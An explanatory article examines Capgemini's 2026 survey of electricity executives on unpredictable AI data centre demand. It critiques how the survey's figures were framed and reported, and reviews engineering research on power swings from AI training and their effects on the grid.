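# Capgemini's 2026 report on AI data centres and unpredictable electricity demand

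## Electricity planning and what AI data centres add to it

*AI meets the grid* (2026), a survey report by the research institute of the French consulting company Capgemini, found that nearly 80% of electricity executives expect demand to become more volatile as AI use grows, and that 77% say they cannot accurately forecast demand from data centres. Data centres house computers that store data and run software for remote users, and the largest new ones draw as much power as a city. Power companies must commit money to plants and lines years before a data centre opens, so a wrong forecast leaves them either short of power or paying for equipment nobody needs.

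### Power, energy and the balance of the grid

Power is the rate at which a customer draws electricity at a given moment, and energy is the amount used over a period. A data centre that draws a steady 100 megawatts (MW, a million watts) uses 100 megawatt-hours (MWh) in an hour, 2,400 MWh in a day and 876,000 MWh in a year. A thousand megawatts make a gigawatt (GW) and a million megawatt-hours make a terawatt-hour (TWh), so this site uses a little under 0.9 TWh a year. The power drawn by a customer, or a group of customers, is called *load*. The fuel bill depends on energy use, while load determines how big the plants, transformers and lines have to be. A site that reaches 100 MW for only one hour a year still needs 100 MW of equipment to supply it.

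A grid's wires store almost no energy, so generators must at every moment supply what customers use plus what is lost along the way. Batteries and hydroelectric reservoirs do store energy, but an operator has to call on them as on any power plant. When demand rises and generation does not, the missing energy first comes from the motion of the generators' heavy rotors, which all turn in step and slow down slightly. Their speed sets the *frequency* of the alternating current, normally 50 cycles per second (hertz, Hz) in Europe and 60 in North America. The frequency falls when there is too little generation and rises when there is too much.

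The more energy the rotors hold, the more slowly the frequency changes. In the first moments after a disturbance, it changes at a rate of f × ΔP / (2 × H × S), where f is the normal frequency, ΔP is the gap between generation and load, S is the capacity of the generators then running, and H is the number of seconds for which the energy stored in their rotors could supply that full capacity. On a 60 Hz system with 100 GW running and H at 4 seconds, a sudden 1 GW shortfall in generation lowers the frequency by 0.075 Hz per second. Protective relays on many 60 Hz systems start cutting off customers at around 59.5 to 59.3 Hz, so at that rate other generators have less than ten seconds to make up the difference.

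*Voltage* is the electrical pressure that pushes current through the wires. Frequency is practically the same across an interconnected system, but voltage varies from place to place. It sags near a heavy load at the end of a weak line and jumps when that load disappears. A swing in demand can therefore upset local voltage even when it is far too small to shift the frequency of the whole system.

The system must also be able to meet *peak demand*, the highest load in a given period, which often comes on a very hot afternoon or a very cold morning. The *reserve margin* is the generating capacity beyond the expected peak, as a percentage of that peak, and it covers breakdowns and extreme weather. With 115 GW of capacity and an expected peak of 100 GW, the margin is 15%. If capacity stays the same, adding 5 GW of data centres that run through the peak hour raises the peak to 105 GW and cuts the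 margin to 9.5%.

### Seconds, days and years

Electricity planners and operators work on several timescales at once. *Electricity Demand and Grid Impacts of AI Data Centers* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a review of the engineering literature, groups the problems that data centres cause by three of these timescales.

Balancing supply and demand from second to second is mostly automatic. Some generators and batteries run with spare capacity and adjust their output as the grid's frequency changes. The difficulty on this timescale is *volatility*, meaning how much and how fast a site's load rises and falls once it is running. Ordinary load is smooth because it combines the demand of many small customers acting independently. The typical swing in their total demand, as a share of that total, is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of customers. For example, if 100,000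 independent households each draw 1 kW on average and typically vary from that by 1 kW, their total of 100 MW typically varies by only about 0.3 MW.

That averaging fails when the parts' power use rises and falls together, as it does for the chips in a large AI cluster. *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026), a report by the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, describes swings of tens of megawatts, around half of rated capacity, in under a second.

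Operators schedule plants hours or days ahead. A large steam plant can need many hours to start, so the operator chooses the next day's plants using a forecast based mostly on the weather, the hour and the day of the week. If load is higher than forecast, the operator has to use fast plants that cost more to run; if it is lower, some plants have been kept ready unnecessarily. Both kinds of unpredictability make scheduling harder. A load that fluctuates sharply forces the operator to keep more plants in reserve even when the forecast average is right, and a load that follows no familiar pattern makes the forecast itself less accurate. Weather forecasts can warn the operator of a heatwave that will raise the load of a million households together, but not of a company's decision to start a large computing job on Tuesday night.

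Companies take years to build power plants and lines. The IEA puts the wait for a transformer at two to three years, for a gas turbine at around five, and for a grid connection at five to ten in many places. When planners decide how much to build, they have to consider *forecast uncertainty*, which is how widely future load could differ from their estimate. Second-by-second volatility hardly affects that decision. Planners may not know whether a developer will build a site at all, how large it will be, or how soon it will be full. According to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, actual peak load is often uncertain even after a data centre is built, because operators add servers gradually and often start with a larger grid connection than they need.

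Volatility and forecast uncertainty are separate problems, though people call both "unpredictable", and a utility could solve one and still have the other. Street lighting is volatile because it goes from nothing to full power at dusk, but planners can forecast it almost to the minute. An aluminium smelter draws nearly the same power day and night once it is running, but while its owner is still choosing between countries, planners don't know whether to count it. A battery can smooth the load of a running site but can't settle whether a proposed one will be built. Of Capgemini's two headline figures, the nearly 80% concerns volatility and the 77% concerns forecasts of data centre expansion.

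### Inside a data centre

Chen and colleagues write that in the United States, a site of under 10 MW may connect to the grid at about 13,000 volts, and one above 100 MW at 115,000 to 230,000 volts. Transformers on the site lower the voltage to a few hundred volts, and converters turn the alternating current into the direct current that computers use.

The computers, or servers, stand in racks about the size of a refrigerator. A conventional rack draws 7 to 10 kilowatts. A rack of AI chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs) that do many calculations in parallel, draws from 30 to more than 100 kilowatts. Almost all of that power turns into heat, so cooling is the other big load. Chilled air is enough for older halls, but dense AI racks need liquid piped to the chips. Engineers express the overhead as the ratio of the site's total power to the power used by its computing equipment. The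 IEA gives 1.1 to 1.2 for the best large sites and 1.5 to 1.7 for older or company-run ones. A site with 100 megawatts of servers can therefore draw from 110 to 170 megawatts in total, so planners can't determine its demand from the number of chips alone.

Two further pieces of equipment guard against power cuts. When the grid supply falters, an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), a bank of batteries or flywheels, immediately takes over and powers the servers until backup generators, traditionally diesel, have started. But when a data centre switches to its own supply, the grid suddenly loses that load. In the frequency formula above, losing a gigawatt of load changes the frequency as much as losing a gigawatt of generation, but raises it instead of lowering it.

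How a data centre's electricity demand varies over time also depends on what its servers are doing. *Training* builds an AI model in long runs on many chips, which alternate between calculating together and exchanging results. A run can continue day and night, and one company chooses when it happens. *Inference* is running the finished model for users, so demand should follow their daily rhythm, but AI agents (programs that carry out many steps on their own) weaken that link because they can keep working with no user waiting. User numbers also don't translate directly into megawatts, because some requests use far more energy than others. By the IEA's figures, a short text query can take a fraction of a watt-hour, and generating a video can take hundreds to thousands of times more.

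It is unclear whether training or inference uses more electricity. The IEA considers that the balance has already shifted decisively to inference. The Capgemini Research Institute, drawing on published estimates, describes training as the driver of demand in 2025 and expects inference to take over by 2030. Outsiders have little evidence to settle the question, because the AI companies that publish energy figures per query have not said how they will divide their planned capacity between the two.

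### How much electricity data centres use

The IEA estimates that data centres used 485 TWh in 2025, slightly more than 1.5% of the world's electricity. According to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, their consumption grew by 17% that year, while total electricity consumption grew by 3%. Consumption at sites that specialise in AI grew by 50%. Data centres still accounted for only about a twelfth of the growth in world consumption, or around 70 TWh out of about 820 TWh. That total is calculated from the 3% growth rate and the world consumption of 28,200 TWh given in the IEA's *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth*.

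Gartner (2026), a market research firm, starts from a lower figure for 2025 and forecasts 26% growth for 2026:

| Part of the load | 2025 (TWh) | 2026 forecast (TWh) | Growth in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI servers | 95 | 175 | 84% |
| Conventional servers | 193 | 195 | 1% |
| Cooling and other equipment | 159 | 195 | 23% |
| All data centres | 447 | 565 | 26% |

Almost all of the growth comes from AI servers and the equipment that cools and supports them. Forecasters are uncertain about how much electricity data centres already use, as well as how much they will use. In the first column, the Gartner and IEA estimates for a year that is already over differ by 38 TWh, which is more than half of the growth the IEA found in that year. The IEA calls data on the sector patchy and builds its own model from server shipments.

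Gartner also puts the power demand of the world's data centres at 104 GW in 2025. Over the 8,760 hours of a year, 447 TWh is an average load of 51 GW. Presumably the larger figure is the most the sites could draw at once. If so, a planner has to estimate where between its average and maximum load a given site will be in the peak hour, and that estimate can double or halve the generating capacity the site seems to need.

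### Why clustering matters

Data centres are concentrated in certain places, so their share of global electricity demand is a poor guide to their share of local demand. The IEA finds that they account for as much as 20–30% of electricity demand in the states, metropolitan areas and regions that host clusters of them. It defines a cluster as a group of sites with at least 500 MW of combined capacity within a 100 km radius, and around 60% of the world's data centre capacity is in such clusters. The United States has 51% of live capacity and 72% of capacity under construction, according to *New data center hotspots are emerging*, an analysis by the energy research firm BloombergNEF (BNEF), and Virginia and Texas each have more capacity than most countries.

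If data centres make up 1.5% of electricity demand, 17% growth in their use adds about a quarter of a percent to the total. The same growth adds more than 4% in one year where they make up 25% of demand, which is twice the rate at which all US electricity demand grew in 2025. Many of the affected utilities are in advanced economies where demand had stagnated for 15 years.

Spare generating capacity elsewhere helps only if the transmission lines in between have room. According to an IEA commentary on Europe, Dublin and Amsterdam have both had to pause new data centre projects for lack of grid capacity. The newest AI sites face the same problem because they are usually near cities. The IEA looked at 21 very large ones in the United States, designed for 600 MW to 5 GW each, and found 19 of them within 65 km of the centre of a city of at least 100,000 people. In many cases, the finished site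 will draw far more power than the nearby city.

Clustering makes both kinds of unpredictability worse. A voltage dip on shared lines reaches every site on them at once, so their responses can add up, unlike those of scattered sites. A local planner also has few projects to average over, so one cancellation can cause a large forecast error. Cancelling a 1 GW campus creates a 1% error on a system with a 100 GW peak, but a 20% error for a utility with a 5 GW peak.

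## What the Capgemini survey asked and what its figures show

The Capgemini Research Institute ran its survey in January 2026 and published the results on 25 June. The 612 electricity executives were directors or more senior, at companies with annual revenue above $500 million that were already working with data centres. The other 175 respondents were senior executives at data centre owners or operators with revenue above $250 million.

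### Who took part

| Region | Electricity executives | Data centre executives |
|---|---|---|
| North America | 232 | 75 |
| Europe | 220 | 70 |
| Asia-Pacific | 90 | 25 |
| Latin America | 70 | 5 |
| Total | 612 | 175 |

Capgemini puts the number of countries at 21, though its own list of them has 25 names.

The survey excluded small municipal utilities, as well as large ones that had not yet dealt with a data centre. Respondents probably know more about data centres than electricity executives in general do, and may worry about them more, so their answers are a poor guide to what all utilities think.

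Many of the 612 respondents don't work for a utility in the usual sense. About 25% are at integrated utilities, which generate power as well as deliver it, 24% at power producers and 16% at grid operators. The remaining 35% are at electricity retailers or energy service companies, which help customers manage their energy use. Capgemini's summary nevertheless describes a share of this whole group as "80% of utilities".

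The percentages are also shares of respondents rather than companies. Several respondents could work for the same company, and Capgemini doesn't publish how many companies are represented. An executive whose company supplies one small data centre counts as much as one whose company supplies fifty large ones.

It is also unclear how many respondents make forecasts themselves. Capgemini Research Institute sorts the electricity executives into nine job functions, including strategy, project development, energy market operations and grid connections, but none is load forecasting or system planning. Some respondents may well do that work in another category. A director of strategy at a utility would normally see the forecasts, but an executive in sustainability or research might know them only second-hand.

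Capgemini also interviewed nearly 20 industry executives, including some from the energy company SSE, the cloud provider Amazon Web Services and the data centre operator CyrusOne. Others came from Emerald AI and Camus Energy, two start-ups that have a commercial interest in the subject because their software helps data centres adjust their load to the grid's needs. The interviews give useful examples of how connection and planning problems arise, but they can't show how common those problems are.

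### The demand questions

Most of the figures on demand are percentages of electricity executives who agreed with a statement. Capgemini published charts for some of these figures, showing the statement and the number of people who answered, but others appear only in the body text.

| What the executives agreed with | Share | How Capgemini published it |
|---|---|---|
| Load will become far more volatile and "peaky" as AI use grows | Nearly 80% | Summary text only |
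| The variability of data centres' demand will be challenging in the next 3–5 years | 79% | Text only |
| AI will force electricity companies to rethink how they forecast, plan and deliver power to data centres | 72% | Text only |
| AI workloads will become even more variable and less predictable in the next 3–5 years | 62% | Text only |
| Developers add to forecast uncertainty by filing requests with several utilities | 82% | Chart, 612 people |
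| Their company can't accurately forecast demand from data centre expansion | 77% | Chart, 612 people |
| Balancing the risk of over-planning for data centres is a growing challenge | 70% | Chart, 612 people |
| Data centre demand will outgrow their ability to expand supply in the next 3–5 years | 77% | Chart, 612 people |
| Data centres will cause a supply shortfall in their region in the next 3–5 years | 68% | Chart, 612 people |

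Capgemini doesn't publish the answer scale, so "agree" may combine people who felt strongly with people who leaned slightly towards yes.

### The headline about demand spikes

The Capgemini Research Institute writes at the top of its summary that 80% of utilities expect "more extreme and less predictable demand spikes". The word "spikes" does not appear in any charted question. The sentence supporting this claim, about volatility and "peakiness", has no chart or number of respondents either. Sogeti, a Capgemini group company, repeats the 80% figure on its page for the report, also without giving the number of respondents.

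The most likely source of the headline is the 79% who said that the variability of data centres' demand will be challenging. If so, the headline has changed the meaning, because that statement contains nothing about extremes or about demand becoming harder to predict. An executive who expects demand to vary as much as it does now could still agree that this will be challenging, if it already causes trouble.

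When Capgemini asked about predictability, 62% of electricity executives and 60% of data centre executives expected AI workloads to become more variable and less predictable. The 62% is about 380 of the 612 electricity executives, whereas 80% would be about 490. These answers concern computing work, which only partly determines load on the grid. Workloads can become more erratic without much effect on the grid if batteries absorb the swings or if a site runs many jobs that peak at different times.

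Capgemini may have asked a separate question about spikes and left it out of the charts, but without the wording, nobody can check what the respondents agreed to. The 62% figure best fits the claim that predictability is declining.

### Two different figures of 77%

In the survey, 77% of respondents agreed with the charted statement "We are not able to accurately forecast electricity demand for data-center expansion". The same share agreed with a separate charted statement that this demand will grow faster than their company can expand supply.

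The first statement covers only data centre expansion, not a utility's forecasts of total demand or next-day demand. Executives whose utility forecasts household and factory demand very well but data centre demand very badly would still agree with it. In its press release, *AI accelerates electricity demand, prompting a new wave of grid adaptation* (2026), Capgemini omits the restriction to data centres and writes that more than three quarters "struggle to forecast future needs accurately".

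Capgemini also gives two different reasons for the 77%. The Capgemini Research Institute's report attributes it to speculative requests, which are applications for power for projects that may never be built or that duplicate an application elsewhere. Capgemini's press release attributes it to AI consumption patterns that are becoming less stable and harder to model. The survey statement gave no reason. Speculative requests better fit a question about expansion, but so would other causes, such as construction delays or uncertainty about how quickly a finished site will fill up. Capgemini could have tested its explanation by checking whether executives who reported speculative requests were more likely to say they can't forecast, but it published no such comparison.

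All 612 people responded to both statements and 77% agreed with each, so at least 54% agreed with both (77% + 77% − 100%). Most respondents therefore believe that data centre demand will outgrow supply and that they can't forecast that demand accurately. These beliefs are compatible, because a planner who expects demand to rise by 500 to 2,000 MW and can add only 300 MW of supply can be sure of a gap without knowing its size.

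A smaller share, 68%, expects an actual shortfall in its own region. It makes sense that this figure is below 77%, because demand can grow faster than supply for a while before a region with spare capacity runs short.

### The 67% and the 19%

The survey's most quoted numbers on speculative requests come from two questions, and Capgemini asked only some of the people who answered the first question to answer the second.

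Capgemini asked 400 executives at integrated utilities, power producers and grid operators whether some of the data centre requests they receive are speculative. It did not ask the retailers or energy service companies. Of the 400, 67% said yes, 28% said no and 5% didn't know. Capgemini then asked the 269 who had said yes to estimate what share of requests may not materialise. Their average answer was 19%, and regional averages ranged from 18% to 21%.

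The 19% is therefore an average estimate among people who had already said there was a problem. To get an average for everyone with an opinion, the 112 people who said no have to go back in. If their "no" counts as an estimate of zero, and the "don't know" answers stay out, the result is

(269 × 19% + 112 × 0%) / 381 = 13.4%.

The "don't know" answers hardly affect the average. Counting them as zero gives 12.8%, and assuming those respondents would have answered 19% on average gives 13.7%. The zero is the weaker assumption, because an executive may consider every request sincere and still expect some projects to fail for lack of money or permits. The true average would then be above 13%.

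The Capgemini Research Institute describes these answers inconsistently. According to the summary, 67% of executives believe that around 19% of requests never materialise, which sounds as though they all gave the same figure. The body of the report changes this to "at least 19%", but 19% is an average, so some of the 269 must have given lower figures unless all of them answered 19%. A large callout presents the 19% as a share of all requests that electricity companies receive, without mentioning the people who said no. The infographic shows the 67% and the 19% side by side, above a source line that gives only the full samples of 612 and 175.

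Even if the executives' average estimate is correct, it doesn't give planners the number they need, because planners work in megawatts and the question was about requests. Suppose a utility has ten requests, eight for 50 MW and two for 1,000 MW. If one of the large projects is speculative, that is 10% of the requests but 42% of the load (1,000 of 2,400 MW). Capgemini also published no median or range, so the 19% could come from general agreement or from a mix of people who said 5% and others who said 60%.

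Other parts of the report suggest that the average estimate of 19% is low. The Capgemini Research Institute notes that the utility AEP Ohio cut its data centre outlook by more than half, and writes in its recommendations that only a fraction of proposed projects get built. Thomson Reuters also writes this. These points are hard to reconcile with the estimate, which implies that about four in five requests succeed. The respondents may have defined failure more narrowly, for example by counting only requests that a developer never meant seriously.

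### Other figures with changing bases

Three more of the survey's demand figures have the same problem. In its infographic, the Capgemini Research Institute reports that 69% of electricity executives expect demand to rise, "driven primarily by data centers". The 69% are 424 people who expected electricity demand of all kinds to rise. Capgemini then asked them which sectors would see a surge, and 72% put data centres among their top three. That is about 305 people, or half of the full sample, and ranking data centres in the top three doesn't necessarily mean considering them the primary driver.

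The Capgemini Research Institute says AI's share of data centre electricity will rise from 25% to 60% in three to five years. But the 25% is an average from 77 executives whose companies already host AI, while the 60% comes from 140 executives whose companies host it or plan to within a year. Some of the increase could therefore come from the difference in who answered. If the companies of the other 98 data centre executives host no AI and count as zero, the current average falls to 11%. The 25% is still close to an independent estimate of the worldwide share. Gartner's figures put AI servers at 21% of data centre consumption in 2025, not counting the electricity used to cool them.

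The survey average looks much too low as an estimate of growth in total consumption. Of the 175 data centre executives, 153 (87%) expect their own electricity use to increase, by about 30% on average over three to five years, or 5% to 9% a year. The IEA found growth of 17% in 2025, and at that rate a 30% increase takes 20 months. In the same chapter, the Capgemini Research Institute cites a Gartner forecast that data centre consumption will rise from 448 TWh in 2025 to 980 TWh in 2030, an increase of 119%.

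Both figures could be right because they measure different things. The survey average gives a company with a few server halls for its own use the same weight as a cloud company building gigawatt campuses, and it can't include companies that don't exist yet. If most of the new load comes from a few large builders, the average executive can expect modest growth while the total more than doubles. A utility that used the 30% as a forecast of total load would then plan for far too little capacity.

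### How the press reported it

Several news stories repeated a mistake from the press release, in which Capgemini writes that 67% of executives refer to "phantom" requests, "with around two in ten (19%) of them never materializing". Grammatically, "them" refers to the phantom requests, so the other 81% would turn into real data centres, which contradicts the term "phantom".

TechRadar's *The challenge is no longer only how much power is needed* and ITPro's *Energy providers are flying blind thanks to unpredictable AI data center demands* both apply the 19% figure to the speculative requests. Salivio's *AI data centre demand outpaces power supply, Capgemini* (2026) contradicts itself. It reports that 67% of executives receive requests that don't lead to consumption, and that about 19% of those requests never materialise. If none of them leads to consumption, all of them have failed to materialise.

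Another error appears in IANS's *AI-driven data centres make power demand prediction harder* (2026), which reports that 67% of executives said phantom requests had made demand harder to predict. Those executives had said only that some requests are speculative. The survey's statement about the effect on forecasts, which 82% accepted, was about developers who apply to several utilities at once.

TechRadar also reports that demand is already outgrowing supply, under a headline about data centres draining more power than the grid can provide, whereas Capgemini asked whether this will happen over the next three to five years. If load exceeded supply, operators or automatic relays would have to cut customers off, and the survey recorded no such events.

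Much of the remaining coverage added nothing to the press release, so repeated reports of the 77% figure still reflect only one survey. Energetica India's *AI-Driven Data Centers Push Power Grids Into Era of Unpredictable Electricity Demand* (2026) opens with Capgemini's first sentences almost word for word, as does Greenberg's *Data Centre Demand Outpacing Support Infrastructure*.

### Sampling error and who chose to answer

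If the respondents were a random sample, the 95% margin of error for a percentage would be about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share who agreed and n is the number of people who answered. The margin is widest when p is 50%, where it is 4 percentage points for the 612 electricity executives, 5 points for the 400 who answered the question on speculative requests, and 7 points for the 175 data centre executives. Only five of the data centre executives were from Latin America, so one different answer would move that group's result by 20 points. Capgemini sensibly combines them with the Asia-Pacific group in its charts.

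The Capgemini Research Institute points out that 79% of executives in the United States say they can't forecast data centre demand accurately, against 77% globally, but given these margins, chance could easily produce a gap that small. Among North American executives, 79% call over-planning a growing challenge, against 70% of the whole sample. That implies about 65% in the other three regions together, and chance is unlikely to explain a 14-point gap between groups of this size.

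However, the sample isn't random. Capgemini doesn't report how it found the executives, how many it approached or how many refused. The formula accounts only for random sampling error, and a survey on the strain from data centres may well attract people who feel that strain. A larger sample would make the estimates more precise but wouldn't remove any such bias.

If only half of all eligible executives would say they can't forecast data centre demand accurately, they would have to be about 3.3 times as likely to take part as the others (0.77/0.23) to make up 77% of the sample. That seems a lot for a business survey, so it is fairly certain that a majority would agree, though the exact percentage is not. The majority who expect less predictable AI workloads, reported as 62%, is less certain because a ratio of only 1.6 could produce that figure from an even split.

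### Opinions and forecast errors

Capgemini asked executives whether they can forecast data centre load "accurately" and left each of them to decide what that means. One executive may find an error of 5% unacceptable, while another may be off by 30% and never have checked. Capgemini could have asked for measured forecast errors, which compare a prediction with what happened. For example, if a utility predicted 800 MW of data centre load for 2025 and its meters recorded 1,000 MW, its forecast was 20% too low. Capgemini could also have asked for the range in which companies expect their data centre load to fall in 2030.

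Some consultancy surveys do ask about experience. KPMG surveyed 100 senior leaders in power, technology and data centres, and nearly half said they had waited three to four years for full electrical service after completing a project. People can misremember how long they waited, but a waiting time is a measurable quantity that others can check against records.

Another weakness of agreement statements is that people tend to agree with what an interviewer puts to them. All four charted statements about forecasting describe a problem. The figures contain a small sign of this tendency. About 502 of the 612 executives agreed that developers add to uncertainty by applying to several utilities. Even if those 502 include all 212 who skipped the question on speculative requests, they also include 290 of the 400 who answered it, and only 269 of those 400 said they receive any such requests. So at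 least 20 or so executives agreed that the practice hurts forecasting without reporting it at their own company, though they may have been thinking of the industry as a whole.

The survey also has no earlier round to compare with, so it can't establish the claim in Capgemini's press release that demand has become "significantly harder to predict". Some answers may also be out of date. Respondents gave their views on natural gas in January, before the Iran conflict began on 28 February and pushed up the price of liquefied gas.

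### Capgemini's interest and the case for the survey

Capgemini sells consulting and technology to the companies it surveyed. According to the Capgemini Research Institute, Capgemini's clients include 12 of the top 20 utilities, and the energy and utilities sector provides 8% of the group's €22.5 billion revenue for 2025, or about €1.8 billion. The head of that business co-wrote the report. The report recommends AI-driven analytics and scenario modelling for dealing with uncertain demand, and its closing pages advertise Capgemini's services.

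None of this is evidence that the answers are false. A commercial interest is more likely to affect which statements a company tests and which results it puts in the headline, and the choice of 80% over 62% is what one would expect from it. But Capgemini also published less alarming results. For example, 72% of the electricity executives expect more efficient hardware and software to significantly reduce the projected growth in demand. Capgemini also printed the statements and the number of respondents for most of its charts, and readers need these to interpret the 19%.

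The survey is worth taking seriously mainly because its respondents work for utilities and grid operators. These companies receive the connection requests, often under confidentiality agreements, and outsiders see only part of them. Respondents who agreed with the statement about forecasting were also admitting a problem at their own company, which is more credible than a complaint about someone else's. Only 43% said their company has a clear process for telling serious data centre customers from speculative ones, so respondents didn't simply agree with everything or present their employers in the best light.

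Many utilities earn a regulated return on what they build, and warning of shortages helps them justify building more. But data centre executives, who have no such incentive, gave almost the same answer when asked whether AI workloads will become less predictable.

Capgemini's sample is large for this kind of research. It includes more than five times as many electricity executives as the 120 US power company and data centre executives Deloitte surveyed in April 2025. Several hundred informed opinions are good evidence of whether people in the industry consider data centre demand hard to forecast, but measuring the size of their forecasting errors requires utilities' records.

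## Power swings from AI computing and forecasting hours ahead

Engineers have measured some of what Capgemini asked executives about. They have recorded how the power load of AI servers changes from second to second, and a forecasting benchmark shows how closely a computer model can predict that load up to a day ahead.

### Why a training run's power swings

An AI model contains billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters, and training corrects them in a long series of small steps. The company divides the work among thousands of GPUs, which all go through the same cycle at every step:

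1. Each chip runs its share of the training data through the model to get predictions, and its power jumps to near the maximum.
2. The chip measures how wrong the predictions were. This takes little computing, so power dips.
3. The chip works backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change, and power rises again.
4. The chips exchange their results and combine them, so that every copy of the model gets the same update. Most of their arithmetic units have nothing to do, and power falls towards the idle level.

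*Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Microsoft, OpenAI and the chip maker NVIDIA, traces the power swings to chips training in lockstep. No chip can start the next step until the slowest one has finished, so their power use dips at the same time. If the dips came at random moments, they would largely cancel out. The synchronized dips can come more than once a second or only every few tens of seconds, depending on the size of the job.

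Engineers can shorten the pause by sending early results while the chips are still computing, but this doesn't eliminate it in most training runs. Letting each chip continue with slightly outdated parameters would remove the shared pause, though the finished model may be less accurate.

Longer pauses also interrupt this cycle. From time to time the run saves a checkpoint, a copy of its progress that it can go back to after a failure, and the chips wait while it saves. According to *Large Loads*, a report by Meier, Wright and colleagues (2026) for the Energy Systems Integration Group, a nonprofit association of power engineers, one broken machine halts the whole job and can remove 30–50% of the active load. The job then reconfigures itself and restarts, and this can happen tens of times a day. If the job is spread over several data centres, a stop at one makes the others pause too.

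Meier and colleagues say the load can drop within microseconds, which can only be true of the chips, because they also say the power supplies in the racks spread any change over up to 50 milliseconds. That is still far too fast for a power plant to follow. Even a quick gas turbine changes its output by only 10 to 20 MW a minute, according to *EasyRider*, a 2026 Stanford University paper by Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues. At that rate, it would take two to four minutes to match a 40 MW drop.

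### Inference and the effect of averaging

An ordinary cloud data centre runs tens or hundreds of millions of separate jobs, and its scheduling software staggers their starts. Its total load therefore changes slowly, over minutes or hours. How well this averaging works depends on how closely the jobs move together. If N servers each typically vary by a fraction s of their average power, and every pair has the correlation ρ (0 for independent, 1 for perfect lockstep), then their total typically varies by

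s × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N).

If the power draw of 1,000 servers varies by 40% each, the total varies by only 1.3% when the servers are independent, but by the full 40% when they move in lockstep. A correlation of 0.1 is enough to raise the variation from 1.3% to 12.7%, and adding more servers barely reduces it. Servers in a training run move nearly in lockstep, so a bigger cluster has bigger power swings.

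Published descriptions of inference's power use conflict. Meier and colleagues write that inference power can fall by 80–90% in under a second. Uptime Institute, which advises data centre operators, says in *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026) that inference doesn't create electrical patterns like those of training. Both can be right, because Meier and colleagues show traces from GPUs, while Uptime Institute is describing whole facilities. A chip that answers one burst of requests and then sits idle has a very jumpy load, but these swings should average out across thousands of chips serving unrelated users.

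The users' daily rhythm doesn't average out, since people in the same region are awake at the same hours. Meier and colleagues report that ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, analysed the cloud data centres on its system. Sites that store data had a nearly constant load, whereas the load of sites that run computations followed demand across the whole system. If inference also follows system demand, it adds load when the grid is already busiest. A sudden surge of interest in an event would also reach many servers at once.

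*AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of the engineering research, compares training to a large, steady industrial load when the data is hourly, because a run keeps its chips busy for days or months. A training site's demand can therefore be very volatile from second to second but steady from hour to hour, while the reverse can be true of an inference site.

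### What the measurements show

Much of the detailed public data comes from small groups of servers. In *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty in AI Training* (2025), the power draw of eight servers training a 70-billion-parameter Llama model follows a square wave, dropping on all eight at once whenever they synchronise. Xie, Kim and colleagues analysed five public traces, each from a single server, in *Large-Scale Data Center Integration in Power Systems* (2026). Power during training cycled about every 10 to 13 seconds. During online inference, most of the variation was over tens of seconds or longer, with a faint regular cycle every 0.75 seconds. In all five traces, changes faster than a second made up less than 1% of the variation in GPU power.

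In Choukse and colleagues' data from a large production job, the swings were faster, with most of their energy between 0.2 and 3 Hz, or one cycle every 0.3 to 5 seconds. The two results are compatible because the length of a cycle depends on the model, the chips and the amount of data in each step. A company can therefore change the frequency of its site's power swings with a software update. After such an update, a utility's study from before the site opened would describe a different load.

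Few megawatt figures are available for power swings at large sites. Choukse and colleagues say the swings can reach tens or hundreds of megawatts, but their main trace covers racks and gives no site total. Ardestani, Piga and colleagues (2026), in *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*, describe a 150 MW data centre at Meta with 83,000 GPUs. They write that training makes power swing across the site, but don't say by how much. The software they built to fill the dips can draw nearly 800 watts per GPU, or 66 MW if every GPU did so at once, which may indicate how large a dip they wanted to be able to fill.

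Jensen and colleagues are more specific, estimating that a job on 50,000 GPUs might draw 35 MW while computing and 7 MW while communicating. The estimate is apparently based on 700 watts per chip and an 80% drop, and it covers only the chips, not the rest of the building. They give Meta's Llama 3 as an example of such a job, but Mughees and colleagues report 16,000 GPUs for the largest Llama 3 model. With that number, the same calculation gives a drop from about 11 MW to 2 MW.

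It is therefore well established that AI training causes synchronised swings in power use. The size of these swings at the grid connection of a 500 MW site is much less certain, because cooling equipment, batteries and other jobs on the site all dilute them.

### Why repeated swings can disturb generators

A single 50 MW dip is a small event on a large grid. The same dip repeated every few seconds can be a bigger problem, because generators and the lines between them have natural frequencies at which they tend to swing. If the load pushes at one of those frequencies, each push adds to the motion left over from the last. For a simple oscillator, the response compared with that to a very slow push of the same size is

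1 / √((1 − r²)² + (2ζr)²),

where r is the frequency of the pushing divided by the natural frequency, and ζ measures how quickly the motion dies away. With ζ at 0.05, pushing at exactly the natural frequency (r = 1) makes the response ten times as large. Pushing twice as fast (r = 2) reduces it to a third. A 50 MW swing can thus be harmless at one frequency and act like a 500 MW swing at another.

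The frequency of a power swing determines which equipment it affects. According to *Reliability Impacts of Large Loads* (Shamseldein, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a companion to the report by Meier and colleagues, swings below about 1 Hz can make groups of generators at opposite ends of long transmission lines move against each other. Swings between 1 and 2.5 Hz involve generators that are close together, often in the same plant. Swings of about 5 Hz or more (7 Hz according to Choukse and colleagues) can twist the shaft that joins a turbine to its generator.

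The 0.2–3 Hz range in the production trace covers the first two cases. Swings in this range can also affect the shafts, because power that switches abruptly between two levels contains faster components at three, five and seven times the basic frequency. If a site's load moves by 60 MW and spends equal time high and low, its basic component is about 38 MW either side of the average, with 13 MW at three times the frequency and 8 MW at five times. A site cycling at 2 Hz would therefore also produce weaker swings at 6 and 10 Hz.

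Damage to a shaft usually builds up slowly through repeated stress. A load with a ten-second cycle puts a generator through 8,640 stress cycles a day, or more than three million a year. Shamseldein and colleagues consider early failure a credible risk when sustained fluctuations exceed 1–2% of a generator's rated power, which is only 5–10 MW for a 500 MW generator. Each generator absorbs only part of a data centre's swing, but that part is larger on a weak grid, where fewer generators share it. Manufacturers keep their shaft fatigue data confidential, so outside engineers often can't calculate the risk properly.

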